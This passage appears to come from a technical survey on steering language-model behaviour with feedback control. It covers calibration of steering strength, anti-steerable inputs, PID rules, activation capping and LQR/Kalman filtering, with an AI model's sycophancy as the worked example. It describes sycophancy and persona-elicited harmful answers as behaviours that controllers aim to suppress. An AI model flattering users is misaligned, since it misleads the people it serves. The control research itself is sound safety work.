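The basic test runs the same prompts with the dial slightly below its present setting, at that setting, and slightly above it. Suppose average sycophancy is 41 with the dial at −1, 50 at 0 and 61 at +1. The slope is 9 points per unit between −1 and 0, 11 between 0 and +1, and (61 − 41)/2 = 10 across the whole range. The first two slopes differ, so the response is not quite a straight line. The curve y = 50 + 10a + a², where a is the dial setting and y is average sycophancy, fits all three results.

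If the operator has only the proxy signal, the same test gives c·g instead of g. That is enough to choose K, because the controller acts on the score m. But the operator needs trusted labels from the different dial settings to tell whether the behaviour changed with the score.

With a slope of 10, a setting of −3 should reduce sycophancy from 50 to 20. On this curve it only falls to 50 − 30 + 9 = 29, as though g were 7. Sycophancy reaches its minimum of 25 at a setting of −5 and rises again below that. A controller with a setpoint of 20 would go past −5 and keep lowering the setting while the error grew. Tests near zero would show only slight signs of this problem.

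### How large a test should be

Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, derives a bound on the error of a test adjustment. For a single dial, pushed in one direction by an amount ε, it comes to

measured slope = g + error, where |error| ≤ Lε/2 + τ/ε + ν

L is the most the slope can change per unit of the dial. By Taylor's theorem, a push of ε changes y by gε, with an error of at most Lε²/2. Dividing by ε gives g and turns the error bound into Lε/2, which is the first term. Curvature can therefore distort the estimate more when the push is large. τ bounds the error in the measured change, such as error from the model sampling its replies at random. Dividing by a small ε magnifies that error, so a push can also be too small. The last term, ν, is sampling error that does not depend on the size of the push, and more conversations reduce it.

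The first two terms are smallest together when

ε = √(2τ/L)

The curve above has L = 2. If τ is 1 point, the best test moves the dial by one unit, and its estimate could be wrong by up to 2 points per unit, before sampling error. For a test of either a quarter of a unit or four units, the error could be as large as 4.25 points per unit. Running the same prompts with and without the adjustment cancels much of the variation between prompts, which lowers τ and makes a smaller test worthwhile. Testing in both directions reduces the error from the curve's bend, because the bend shifts both results equally and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

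Operators will rarely know L or τ, and Erramilli did not estimate them in the paper's experiments. As a rough substitute, they can repeat the test with the adjustment halved and then doubled. If the slope changes steadily with the size of the adjustment, curvature is the main problem. If the slope varies erratically at the smaller sizes, noise is the main problem.

The full lemma covers tests that adjust several parts of a model at once. Each test measures a weighted sum of the separate effects, which can be worked out by testing enough different combinations. This can reduce the number of tests needed when only a few parts matter. Erramilli tried it on a small transformer with 32 places to intervene, four of which accounted for nearly all the effect. Twelve combined tests predicted the results of new combinations as well as 32 tests analysed by ordinary regression, with an R² (the share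 of the variation that a prediction explains) of about 0.93 in both cases.

### Testing at the strength that will be used

With access to a model's weights, an operator can compute the local slope for every component in one backward pass, the same calculation that training uses. These slopes describe infinitesimal adjustments, so they may need correction before they can predict the effects of real ones. Erramilli defines the calibration dimension as the smallest number of fitted corrections with which the local slopes predict, to within a chosen tolerance, the responses to adjustments not used in the fitting. If the dimension is zero, the slopes are accurate enough without correction. If it is one, a single gain multiplies all of them. If it is two, there might be separate gains for two groups of components. Fitting r corrections takes on the order of r well-chosen tests, far fewer than measuring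 every effect again would require.

In the running example, the local slope predicts a change of −30 at a setting of −3, but the true change is −21, so multiplying the prediction by a gain of 0.7 corrects it. At a setting of −1 the right gain is 0.9, so a fitted gain applies only to the setting at which the operator fitted it.

Erramilli tested the single-gain case on the same small transformer, which had learned to predict artificial sequences of symbols. At the larger of two strengths, the effects saturated, so the real responses were smaller than the local slopes predicted, and held-out R² was 0.818. A single fitted gain raised R² to 0.960, close to the 0.969 achieved by re-estimating the effects with full-strength tests. Eight test adjustments were enough to reach 0.948. A gain fitted on some batches of sequences also worked on another batch. At the smaller strength, the gain raised R²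 from 0.943 to 0.963.

No choice of gain can correct an estimate that leaves out an interaction between adjustments. In GPT-2, Erramilli disabled two groups of attention heads that affect the model's preference for the correct name in a sentence. Disabling one group lowered the preference by 0.30, and disabling the other raised it by 2.27. If these effects were additive, disabling both groups would have raised the preference by 1.97, but it rose by only 0.14. The second group suppresses names that the first group promotes, so it has little to suppress when the first is disabled. The effects of other paired adjustments, such as a steering vector and an edited system prompt, may not add up either, so an operator should test them together.

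The effects of steering several layers sometimes add up. Erramilli steered eight layers of Qwen2.5-7B in various combinations and measured the model's tendency to refuse a request. A response model that added the layers' effects, with corrections for scale, reached a held-out R² of 0.983, and 28 extra terms for pairs of layers brought no detectable improvement. This is good evidence that a simple response model can be enough, but the held-out strength, 0.75, lay between the two strengths used for fitting, 0.5 and 1.0, so the test provides little evidence about stronger steering. The experiment also measured the probability of the reply's opening words, not the content of a finished reply.

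### The shape of the dose-response curve

A dose-response curve plots the behaviour against a range of strengths. Kelkar and colleagues studied sycophancy with a procedure that an operator could copy. They tried four strengths in each direction, used half of the questions to choose the best strength for each vector, and measured its effect on questions mostly outside that half. They also steered with ten random vectors at the same strength to see how much of the effect came merely from disturbing the model.

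On Gemma, random vectors hardly changed the model's preference for the sycophantic answer. On Qwen, they reduced it by an average of 0.76 in log-odds, with a standard deviation of 0.91 between vectors. The vectors chosen to reduce sycophancy beat that average by only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations. Some of Qwen's apparent response to the chosen vectors may therefore be a reaction to any large push, and the researchers would have attributed all of it to the vectors' direction if they had not tested random ones.

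Two of their other vectors, for the roles of "Scientist" and "Contrarian", reduced sycophancy on Gemma when added and on Qwen when subtracted. An operator who moves to a new model therefore has to remeasure g, including its sign.

Response curves that reverse direction, like the one in the example, seem to be common. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that the expression of a trait typically rose at low steering strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones and then declined, while coherence and relevance fell throughout. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) found three response patterns among five traits. For autonomy and deference, the effect grew with strength until the output suddenly collapsed. For eagerness to use tools, medium strengths made performance worse and high strengths pushed the model into a different, stable pattern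 of behaviour. For persistence and risk calibration, steering suppressed the model's habit of asking the user without replacing it with another behaviour, so no strength produced the intended result.

How well a probe measured a trait did not predict the shape of that trait's response curve. Steering failed for risk calibration, whose probe had an R² of 0.795, but worked for deference, whose probe had a lower R² of 0.737. The operator therefore has to measure the curve by experiment and limit the steering strength to the range where the slope keeps its sign and the text stays coherent.

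### Inputs that move the wrong way

A model's average response to an adjustment can rise smoothly even when its response to many individual inputs falls. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) were the first to examine this at scale, in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered two models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to the model's preference for the target answer against steering strength, and called its slope the steerability. When they calculated the slope for each question separately, it was negative for almost half of the questions in several datasets. They called these questions anti-steerable.

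A vector unrelated to the behaviour would also push the model towards it on roughly half of the questions and away from it on the rest. A share near one half therefore suggests that the vector has largely missed the behaviour, and flipping its sign would not help. Tan and colleagues found some evidence that such vectors pick up the form of the answer instead. The slope often depended on whether the target answer was labelled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", although they had balanced the training examples for both.

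Suppose that g is 15 for three quarters of the assistant's conversations and −5 for the rest. The average is 10, as the operator assumed. With the dial at −3, the larger group falls from 50 to 5 and the smaller group rises from 50 to 65. The batch average is 20, which is the target, so the controller makes no further correction, even though a quarter of conversations now contain more flattery than before the adjustment. If a disturbance raises the average, the controller will lower the dial further and increase the flattery in those conversations again.

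The average response also depends on the mix of users. If the second group grew to half of all conversations, average g would fall to 5. Above three quarters, average g would be negative and the loop would move the reading in the wrong direction. A controller that sets the strength separately for each conversation has this problem immediately, because in the second group a high reading leads to stronger steering, which raises the reading further.

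Operators should therefore estimate g separately for the kinds of input they can tell apart, such as languages, topics, or questions of opinion and of fact. They should report both the average and the share of inputs on which the adjustment has the opposite of the intended effect. g can also vary with the prompt. Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors mostly kept working when they added instructions to the system prompt or the user's message, but less well on average. The vectors worked best where the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem for operators, who usually steer to get behaviour that the model does not show by itself.

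### What predicts an unreliable response

Measuring g for every candidate vector and kind of input takes a lot of computation, so several researchers have looked for signs in the activations that steering will be unreliable. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested difference-of-averages vectors on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions, and when activations with and without the behaviour were better separated along the vector.

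*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) compared several such measures on six models and 38 datasets. The best predictor of the response slope, with a correlation of 0.76, was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the average difference divided by the total variance within the two sets. In artificial data, where the researchers knew the true direction of the behaviour, the ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how well the averaged vector matched that direction. A plausible explanation is that noisy examples give a vector that partly captures something other than the behaviour. The evidence is correlational, though, and comes from multiple-choice questions.

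A direction that detects a concept very well can still push behaviour the opposite way. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found such directions in single attention heads in all 15 combinations of model and concept they tested. One direction in Qwen 2.5 14B identified wealth-seeking answers with an AUC of 0.97, yet adding more of it steadily made the model less inclined to seek wealth. Unlike the reversal in Tan's anti-steerable questions, this one holds on average over inputs, so changing the direction's sign can correct it.

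Torop and colleagues check for reversed directions without generating text. They push one attention head while the model reads a question, then look at later heads that also detect the concept. If those heads' readings fall when the push should raise them, the direction is probably inverted. On 90 directions chosen as clear examples of inverted or normal behaviour, the check got the sign right 81% of the time. They then used it to flip signs in a standard method that steers many heads at once, and results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%. The check is useful for screening, but it is wrong on about one in five clear cases, so it cannot replace measuring the behaviour.

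Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, offers one reason why a concept that can be detected in a model's activations can't always be steered there. In one model, a trained probe classified concepts with over 93% accuracy at every layer, but steering the early layers had no effect. Steering depended on whether the model's output stage could already decode the concept from the layer being steered. Billa measured this by applying the output stage directly to intermediate activations and counting how often it produced the right word. The highest score at any layer predicted how strongly a concept would respond to steering, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models.

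The same measurements distinguish three kinds of failure. A layer may not represent the concept yet, so no steering there will work. It may represent the concept in a form that the output stage cannot decode directly, so steering with a simple difference of averages fails, though a more elaborate method might work. Or the layer may be unstable, so that later layers amplify any small push unpredictably. Billa's tests used single-word answers, and it is unclear how well the scores would carry over to a behaviour like sycophancy, which is spread over a whole reply.

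*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi et al., 2026) traces much of the unpredictability to curvature, the quantity L in Erramilli's bound. In three models, a tiny change in the steering vector along a few directions produced large shifts that differed from input to input. Typically only 1% to 5% of an averaged vector's squared length lies along these directions, but that part pushed behaviour the wrong way on most inputs. Subtracting it improved steering in all 25 of the paper's tests on generated text. On three of four tasks, however, the averaged vector had the wrong sign at most layers, so an operator also needs to check the sign.

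### Drift without any adjustment

Behaviour can also move over a conversation while the dial stays still, and a careless test will count that movement as part of the response. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measured how far models' next-word probabilities diverged from those of GPT-4.1, which served as a stand-in for staying on task. In one experiment, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while new instructions pressed for a more conversational style. Over eight turns the divergence went up and down without building up. The researchers fitted a straight line to the change from one turn to the next,

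change in D = A − B·D

where D is the divergence. The change is zero at D = A/B, which they call the equilibrium. For Llama 3.1 8B, A was 29.2 and B was 1.43, which gives an equilibrium of 20.4.

Restating the original instructions lowered that estimate to 17.6, but the estimate for Llama 3.1 70B rose from 14.8 to 15.7. The evidence for reminders is stronger in a second experiment, where models played customers of a shop or an airline. Reminders at the fourth and seventh turns reduced average divergence by 6% to 12% in all three models, and a judge model's ratings of how well the three kept to their goals rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

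Dongre and colleagues interpret the fitted line as a force that pulls the model back towards its equilibrium, but the fit is weak evidence for this because most values of B were close to 1. When B = 1, the next turn's divergence does not depend on the present one, so readings that vary at random around a fixed level would give the same result. With reminders, B for the 8B model was 2.44, which taken literally means that each deviation overshoots the equilibrium and grows by 44% per turn, so the figure of 17.6 is doubtful. The experiments do show that drift need not accumulate, at least over short conversations. They do not show whether sycophancy behaves the same way, since a model can diverge from GPT-4.1 without flattering anyone.

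If a behaviour carries over from turn to turn, the length of the test affects the estimate of g. Suppose each unit on the dial adds 2.5 points of sycophancy per turn, and a quarter of any excess fades each turn (B = 0.25). The effect is 2.5 points after one turn and about 4.4 after two, and it settles at 2.5/0.25 = 10. A test on single replies would put g at a quarter of its eventual value. The test has to run until the behaviour settles, and it should compare adjusted with unadjusted conversations at the same turn, so that drift common to both cancels out. The effect of a reminder, however, may wear off. In some of Dongre and colleagues' conversations, the divergence dropped after a reminder and then began to climb again. The operator has to measure how long the effect lasts to know how often to repeat the reminder.

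## Choosing a feedback rule

With a calibrated signal and an estimate of g, the operator can decide how the dial should respond to an error. Industrial controllers mostly combine three kinds of response. Proportional action depends on the present error, integral action on the sum of past errors, and derivative action on how fast the error is changing. To compare them on the sycophancy example, assume that readings are exact, so m equals y, and that each new setting takes effect in the next batch of conversations.

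### Proportional and integral action

A proportional rule works out the setting afresh from each error:

a = K(r − m)

The earlier closed-loop example used an integral rule, which added each correction to the existing setting, so the dial setting was always K times the sum of the errors so far. With the same gains (K = 0.05, k = 0.5), both rules begin with the same correction.

| Rule | Start | Batch 1 | Batch 2 | Batch 3 | Settles at |
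|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 50 | 35 | 42.5 | 38.75 | 40 |
| Integral | 50 | 35 | 27.5 | 23.75 | 20 |

Once sycophancy has fallen to 35, the error is half as large, so the proportional rule moves the dial from −1.5 to −0.75 and sycophancy rises to 42.5. Sycophancy eventually settles at 40, where the error of −20 gives a setting of −1, which keeps sycophancy at 40. Some error always remains, because the rule would return the dial to zero if the error were zero. Engineers call this the steady-state error, and here its size is the original error of 30 divided by 1 + k.

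Raising the gain doesn't help much in this loop. At k = 1, sycophancy alternates between 50 and 20, and above 1 the swings grow, so no proportional rule can hold sycophancy below 35. A gain of 9, as in Bechhoefer's example, needs a system whose output changes gradually enough for the controller to correct it as it moves. The operator could also add a fixed setting of −3 and let the proportional rule make adjustments around it. That removes the error while d stays at 50, but if d rises to 60, sycophancy settles at 26.7, compared with 30 under the fixed setting alone.

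The integral rule leaves no steady-state error because the dial keeps moving until the error is zero. Its gain also has a limit, because each batch multiplies the error by 1 − k, where k is the loop gain. A gain of 1 removes the error in one step. With a gain of 1.5 and a setpoint of 20, the value goes 50, 5, 27.5, 16.25 and so on, repeatedly going past the setpoint, which is called overshoot. Above a gain of 2, the swings grow.

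Overshoot also happens at low gains if the behaviour carries over from turn to turn. In the earlier case, each unit on the dial adds 2.5 points per turn and a quarter of any excess fades. An integral rule with K = 0.05, acting after every turn, brings sycophancy down to about 20 in five turns. By then the dial has reached −4.8, although −3 would be enough to hold sycophancy at that level, and sycophancy keeps falling to 11.6 before it rises again. Adding a proportional term with a gain of 0.1 stops the fall at 18.7. The proportional term supplies much of the early correction and shrinks with the error, so the integral builds up less.

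Derivative action adds a multiple of the latest change in the error. When the error is shrinking fast, this term eases the dial back before the behaviour reaches the setpoint, which often reduces overshoot. But adding it to the purely integral rule above, with a gain of 0.2, increases the overshoot from 8.4 to 9.5 points, because the term also slows the early descent and gives the integral more time to build up. Derivative action is also the most sensitive of the three to noise, since it depends on the difference between two readings.

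### When the dial reaches its limit

Suppose the assistant's text becomes incoherent below a setting of −2, so the operator restricts the dial to between −2 and 0. Sycophancy then cannot go below 30. Engineers call it saturation when the rule computes a setting outside the permitted range.

Saturation is a particular problem for integral action because it causes integral windup. While the dial is stuck at its limit of −2, the error stays at −10 and the rule keeps adding −0.5 to its running total after every batch. After 20 such batches the total is about −12. If the users then change and d falls to 30, the right setting is −1, but the dial stays at −2 until the total climbs back from −12 to −2 at 0.5 per batch. That takes another 20 batches, during which sycophancy stays at 10, half the intended level.

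The usual remedy is to stop the accumulated error from growing while the dial is at its limit. The controller in *Noise Out, Bias In* leaves the accumulated error unchanged at any step where the calculated steering strength falls outside the permitted range. With this change, the dial in the example would start to move back after the first low reading.

An operator can easily choose an unreachable setpoint without knowing it. The response curve in the previous section never went below 25, and the measured rate from the judge with 5% false alarms could never fall to the 2% that the operator wanted. A guard against windup speeds up recovery but does not make the setpoint reachable. If the dial stays at its limit for many batches, the operator should recheck the setpoint, the signal and the response.

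### Layers in place of time

Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, applied all three kinds of action inside a language model, with the model's layers in place of time. Their method, PID Steering, starts from two sets of prompts, one with the wanted property and one without it. At each layer ℓ, the error e(ℓ) is the difference between the average activations for the two sets. The method then adds the following vector to the activations:

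u(ℓ) = K_P·e(ℓ) + K_I·[e(1) + … + e(ℓ − 1)] + K_D·[e(ℓ) − e(ℓ − 1)]

Several popular steering methods use only a multiple of e(ℓ), the difference of averages at the layer they steer. Nguyen and colleagues therefore interpret them as proportional control, and derive a steady-state error for them. To a first approximation, the average error changes from one layer to the next by

e(ℓ + 1) = A·[e(ℓ) − u(ℓ)] + w

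where A describes how a layer transforms a small difference, on average over prompts, and w is a disturbance that arises because prompts differ. If u is p times e, and A and w stop changing, the error settles at

e = w/[1 − A(1 − p)]

A is a matrix in a real model, but we treat it as a number here for simplicity. With A = 1, p = 0.5 and w = 1, the error settles at 2. It settles at zero only if w is zero, whatever the gain. An integral term can cancel only the part of w that a push at the previous layer can produce.

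The paper also gives a condition for stability with integral action, q + Mh < 1, where M bounds the size of A, q bounds the size of A(1 − p), and h is the integral gain. The condition is correct if the error is a single number and A is constant and positive. However, the proof for a whole network contains a sign mistake. The proof bounds the error with a two-by-two matrix that should have no eigenvalue above 1, but the matrix as written has one for any positive integral gain, so the bound grows from layer to layer. The evidence for stability in real models is therefore experimental.

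Those experiments agree with the theory. Nguyen and colleagues tracked how much of the initial error remained at each layer of a randomly initialised 150-layer network and of Qwen2.5-3B. Under proportional control, the error levelled off above zero. With the integral term added, it overshot zero by a large amount and then stayed close to zero. Adding the derivative term reduced the overshoot.

For a practical test they used 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text, and a classifier that counted toxic continuations.

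| Steering | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.17% | 5.80% |
| Proportional, each layer measured without steering the earlier ones | 1.12% | 1.78% |
| Proportional, each layer measured after steering the earlier ones | 0.68% | 1.21% |
| Proportional, integral and derivative, measured the same way | 0.51% | 0.72% |

Most of the reduction in toxicity comes from proportional steering, and some comes from measuring each layer after steering the ones before it. The integral and derivative terms reduce toxicity further in both models, but only by about the standard deviation between runs. When the researchers varied the gains on Gemma, toxicity fell sharply as the integral gain rose from 0 to 0.05, then levelled off. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1 to 51.3 on Gemma and from 65.3 to 64.5 on Llama.

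### Whether PID Steering is feedback at all

In *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) object that PID Steering computes its control signals offline, which makes it effectively open-loop. Their method recalculates the control signal from the current activation at every layer.

The definitions in the PID Steering paper support this, since both averages in e(ℓ) come from training prompts. Once the researchers have computed the vectors, the model adds the same ones in every conversation, whether that conversation is far from the target or already there. In the sycophancy example, this is like running the controller on test conversations, recording the settings it reaches, and replaying them in deployment.

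The method does use feedback earlier, when the researchers design the steering vectors. In the version with the best results, they steer one layer, measure how the training prompts' activations have changed at the next, and use that error to compute the next vector. Steering therefore affects later errors, as the steady-state analysis requires, but only during this design stage and only on average over the training prompts. The paper also defines a simpler version that measures every layer without steering. In that version, no correction influences later errors, so the integral term is just a sum of differences from earlier layers.

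Directional ablation, an older method that PID Steering can extend, uses the live activation by removing its component along the steering vector, but the vector is still fixed in advance. The toxicity results are therefore good evidence that PID Steering is a better way to design fixed steering vectors, but they give little evidence of how well a model would withstand disturbances absent from the training prompts.

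### Rules that use live readings

An integral rule that uses live readings can find the right steering strength for each input without knowing it in advance. *Noise Out, Bias In* shows this in a stability analysis of a diffusion language model. The analysis assumes that the probability of a chosen answer partly carries over from one refinement step to the next and rises in proportion to the steering strength. Under these assumptions, each input has its own minimum strength for reaching the setpoint. Proportional control stops short of the setpoint, whereas under proportional–integral control, for a range of gains, the accumulated error converges to the needed strength divided by the integral gain. In the sycophancy example with carry-over, the needed strength is −3 and the integral gain is 0.05, so the accumulated error converges to −60. The analysis holds only until the model commits to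 an answer, so the controller has a limited number of steps to reach the setpoint.

Integral action can also overcome a threshold below which steering has no effect. *Closing the Loop* describes such a case in a model that generates music. The steering acts on an encoding that keeps only the strongest features, so weak steering is lost. The controller accumulates the error over successive notes, strengthening the steering until it takes effect.

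*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) uses feedback to decide when to steer a language model, with the strength fixed. At every token, the controller projects the live activation onto the steering direction and calculates the error between the result and a setpoint. It then sets the probability of steering that token based on the present error and a running average of recent errors. The paper calls this average a leaky integral because old errors gradually drop out of it.

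A leaky integral cannot wind up without limit, because an average is never larger than the largest error in it, but it leaves a steady-state error. Suppose the sycophancy controller sets the dial from an average that gives a weight of 0.1 to the newest error and 0.9 to the previous average, with a loop gain of 9. The original error of 30 shrinks by a factor of 1 + 9 to 3, as it would under proportional control, so sycophancy settles at 23. A proportional rule with a gain of 9 would be unstable in this loop. The leaky rule is stable because each new reading gets only a tenth of the weight. In Eshraghi and colleagues' stability condition, the largest permitted integral gain also rises with the length of the memory.

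The tests used Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and aimed to reduce toxicity or to elicit fear or sadness. When only a small share of the tokens could be steered, the controller achieved two to three times the effect of choosing tokens at random or by the model's uncertainty. For the two emotions, steering about half of the tokens gave 89% to 92% of the effect of steering all of them. In a separate instruction-following test on Gemma, steering every token raised perplexity, a measure of how unnatural the text is, from 23.0 to 41.2. Steering half of the tokens with the controller raised it only to 23.9.

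Most of the benefit seems to come from having a live reading, and the running average adds little. A simpler rule that steers a token whenever the live reading falls below a threshold raised perplexity to 24.5 and did almost as well on most measures. The running average helped mainly when the controller could steer very few tokens.

*Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* compared constant steering with proportional–integral–derivative feedback control for making a robot arm move higher or faster in four sets of simulated tasks. Without steering, the robot completed 71.37% of tasks on average. The strongest constant steering cut this to 27.37% when targeting height and 1.8% when targeting speed. With feedback control and a steering coefficient limited to between 0 and 20, the robot completed 71% of tasks when targeting height and 72.5% when targeting speed.

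The feedback controller hardly changed the arm's movement, though. Its speed setpoint was 30 centimetres per second, but the arm averaged 14.3 over the four sets of tasks, compared with 14.2 without steering. The average height did not rise either. Success therefore stayed near the baseline largely because the robot's behaviour barely changed. The setpoints were also beyond anything the unsteered robot reached, so they may not have been attainable.

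A second benchmark in the same paper, BridgeData V2, provides better evidence. With feedback, a measure of how high and how long the arm stayed up rose from 39.15 to 47.28, and the success rate went from 40% to 46%. Constant steering raised the measure by about as much, to 47.96, but the success rate fell to 12.5%.

A feedback rule cannot make up for an adjustment whose effect is unpredictable. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, Zhang (2026) applied a fixed pattern of adjustments to at most eight attention heads of Qwen3-4B. A controller scaled the whole pattern according to the gap between a target and the model's average preference for the correct answer to a batch of multiple-choice questions. Zhang ran 48 trials in each of two subject areas. In one condition, the direction of the adjustments came from comparing each test question with a copy in which the right answer and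 a wrong one had swapped places. The controller reached between 38 and 47 of the 48 targets in this condition, depending on how Zhang had selected the heads.

An operator has no such copy for a user's question. With fixed directions averaged over training questions, the controller reached only 7 or 8 of the 48 targets, and the model was already within tolerance of 3 to 6 of them before any steering. One reason is that, on science and mathematics questions, the preference for the correct answer rose steadily with the dose in four of eight repetitions and fell steadily in the other four. A controller designed for a rising response would push the model away from its target when the response falls.

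The pushes in the successful condition also changed the model's next-word probabilities on unrelated questions, by more than a hundred times the tolerance Zhang had set. Good tracking of the target therefore does not show that side effects are small.

An operator without access to activations can still use an accumulating rule by adjusting the assistant's instructions. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, had a small model score the hostility of each user message. A controller added up the scores, subtracted a fixed amount each turn, and kept the total within limits. When the total was high, or a single message was hostile enough, the controller instructed the assistant to respond to the evidence and not to the tone. Sharma tested this with four frontier models, each of which also judged the replies of all four. The regulated assistant was rated calmer in 15 of the 16 combinations of assistant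 and judge, and the difference was significant in 13.

Engineers would call most of this feedforward control, because the controller measures the disturbance (hostile users) rather than the assistant's behaviour. It therefore can't detect when the instruction doesn't work. Sharma also did not compare the controller with a permanent instruction to stay calm, so the experiments don't show how much the accumulation contributes.

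### Clamps and setpoints

The rules so far try to bring the signal to a chosen value, whether it is above or below that value. A clamp acts only when the signal crosses a limit in one direction. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a clamp that acts along the direction for a model's default assistant state. This is the clamp whose English threshold Yoo and colleagues found unsuitable for 30 other languages.

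To find the direction, Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, such as a bard, a consultant and a ghost, and subtracted the average activations in those roles from the average in the default state. They then restricted the activation h at a layer as follows:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

where v is the direction, scaled to length 1, h·v is the activation's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 8, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the rule adds 2v and moves the position to exactly 5. They call this activation capping. It needs no integral term and cannot overshoot at that layer, because the rule changes the same quantity that it measures, by a known amount and with no delay.

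The best threshold was the 25th percentile of positions among 912,000 replies, some from the default assistant and some from other roles. That is close to the average position of an ordinary assistant reply, so the cap must also act on many conversations in which nothing is wrong. Capping a single layer had too little effect, so Lu and colleagues capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a persona to elicit them. Performance did not decline on four benchmarks covering instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the threshold and layers based on results from these same tests, so an operator should expect somewhat weaker results on new prompts.

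The clamp controls position along the axis exactly, but it affects harm only to the extent that position and harm are related. To measure this relation, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The correlation between position in the first turn and the rate of harmful answers in the second was between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounted for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave many more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare close to the assistant end.

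A signal like this suits a clamp better than a setpoint, because a high reading is reliably a good sign but a low one means only that something may be wrong. A setpoint controller would also push unusually assistant-like replies down towards the average, out of the region where harm is rarest. The model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message and very little on its own previous position, so a rule that uses past errors would gain little from them.

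A clamp is preferable when the behaviour is acceptable over a range and harmful only beyond one limit. Toxic language is a clear example, since no operator wants to raise it to a target. A setpoint makes sense when both too much and too little of the behaviour are bad, and the signal measures it well above and below the target.

A sycophancy level of 20 could be either a target or a ceiling. Suppose the users change and d drops to 10. A controller that holds sycophancy at 20 would turn the dial up to +1, adding back 10 points of flattery. That may be right if the operator chose 20 because a lower level made the assistant needlessly cold. If 20 was meant as a ceiling, the operator can keep the integral rule but forbid settings above zero. The rule then needs its guard against windup. Without it, the rule would accumulate errors of the opposite sign while sycophancy stayed low, and would respond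 late when the flattery came back.

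## Optimal control with noisy measurements

An operator with one dial and one signal can find a good gain by trial and error, but a controller that adjusts thousands of activations at every layer has far too many gains to tune this way. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which dates from 1960, calculates the gains from a model of how the system responds and from how much deviations from the target matter relative to the effort of correcting them.

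### The linear quadratic regulator

Let x be the deviation of sycophancy from its target, y − 20, and let u be the change in the dial setting after a batch. If readings are exact and g is 10, then

x(t + 1) = x(t) + 10·u(t)

The regulator chooses the changes that minimise a total cost over T batches:

J = Q·x(T)² + the sum over earlier batches of [Q·x(t)² + R·u(t)²]

Q sets the penalty for deviation and R sets the penalty for effort. Because the penalty squares each deviation, missing by 20 points once adds as much as missing by 10 points four times. With Q = 1 and R = 100, moving the dial by one unit carries the same penalty as being 10 points off target for one batch.

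The calculation runs backwards from the last batch, when it is too late to correct anything and a deviation simply costs Q·x². Let S(t)·x² be the lowest possible cost from batch t onwards, starting with a deviation of x. For any system of the form x(t + 1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t), the recursion is

K(t) = A·B·S(t + 1) / [R + B²·S(t + 1)]

S(t) = Q + A²·S(t + 1)·R / [R + B²·S(t + 1)]

The recursion starts from S(T) = Q, and the best change at each step is u(t) = −K(t)·x(t). In the example, A is 1 because a deviation persists until the controller removes it, and B is 10. The gain for the final change is 10/200 = 0.05, the same value that the earlier examples used, so K = 0.05 is the best choice for an operator who cares only about the next batch. The gain is slightly higher for earlier corrections because more batches benefit from them. It is 0.06 one step earlier, then 0.0615, and it settles at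 0.0618. At that value the loop gain is about 0.62, and an initial deviation of 30 shrinks to 11.5, 4.4 and 1.7.

The operator still has to choose R. The loop gain falls to 1/3 if R is 600 and rises to 1 if R is 0, which means effort is not penalised. In larger systems, x and u are vectors and A, B, Q and R are matrices, but the recursion works the same way.

### Filtering the reading

In practice the controller doesn't know x. In the earlier calibration example, one batch's score left the true level of sycophancy uncertain by 5 points. Suppose the level also drifts at random between batches, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A high reading could then reflect a rise in sycophancy or measurement noise.

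The Kalman filter is an observer that weighs these two explanations. It keeps a running estimate of y and updates it in two steps:

prediction = last estimate + 10·u

new estimate = prediction + L·(reading − prediction)

The weight L is P/(P + V), where P is the variance of the prediction's error and V is the variance of the reading's error, here 25. After each update, P becomes (1 − L)·P plus the variance of the drift, here 4. In the example, L settles at about 0.33, and the estimate's error then has a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 5 for a raw reading.

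Suppose the filter's estimate is 50. The regulator moves the dial by −1.85, so the filter predicts 31.5. If the next reading is 37.5, the filter counts about a third of the gap as real change and raises its estimate to 33.5. The regulator then acts on a deviation of 13.5 from the target, instead of the 17.5 given by the raw reading.

The regulator's gain K did not change when the readings became noisy, and L does not depend on R. If the model is linear and correct, the noise is Gaussian with known variance, and the cost is quadratic, the operator can design the filter and the regulator separately, and no other controller has a lower expected cost. This result is called the separation principle, and the combined design is called LQG, for linear quadratic Gaussian. Acting on the estimate as if it were the truth is called certainty equivalence.

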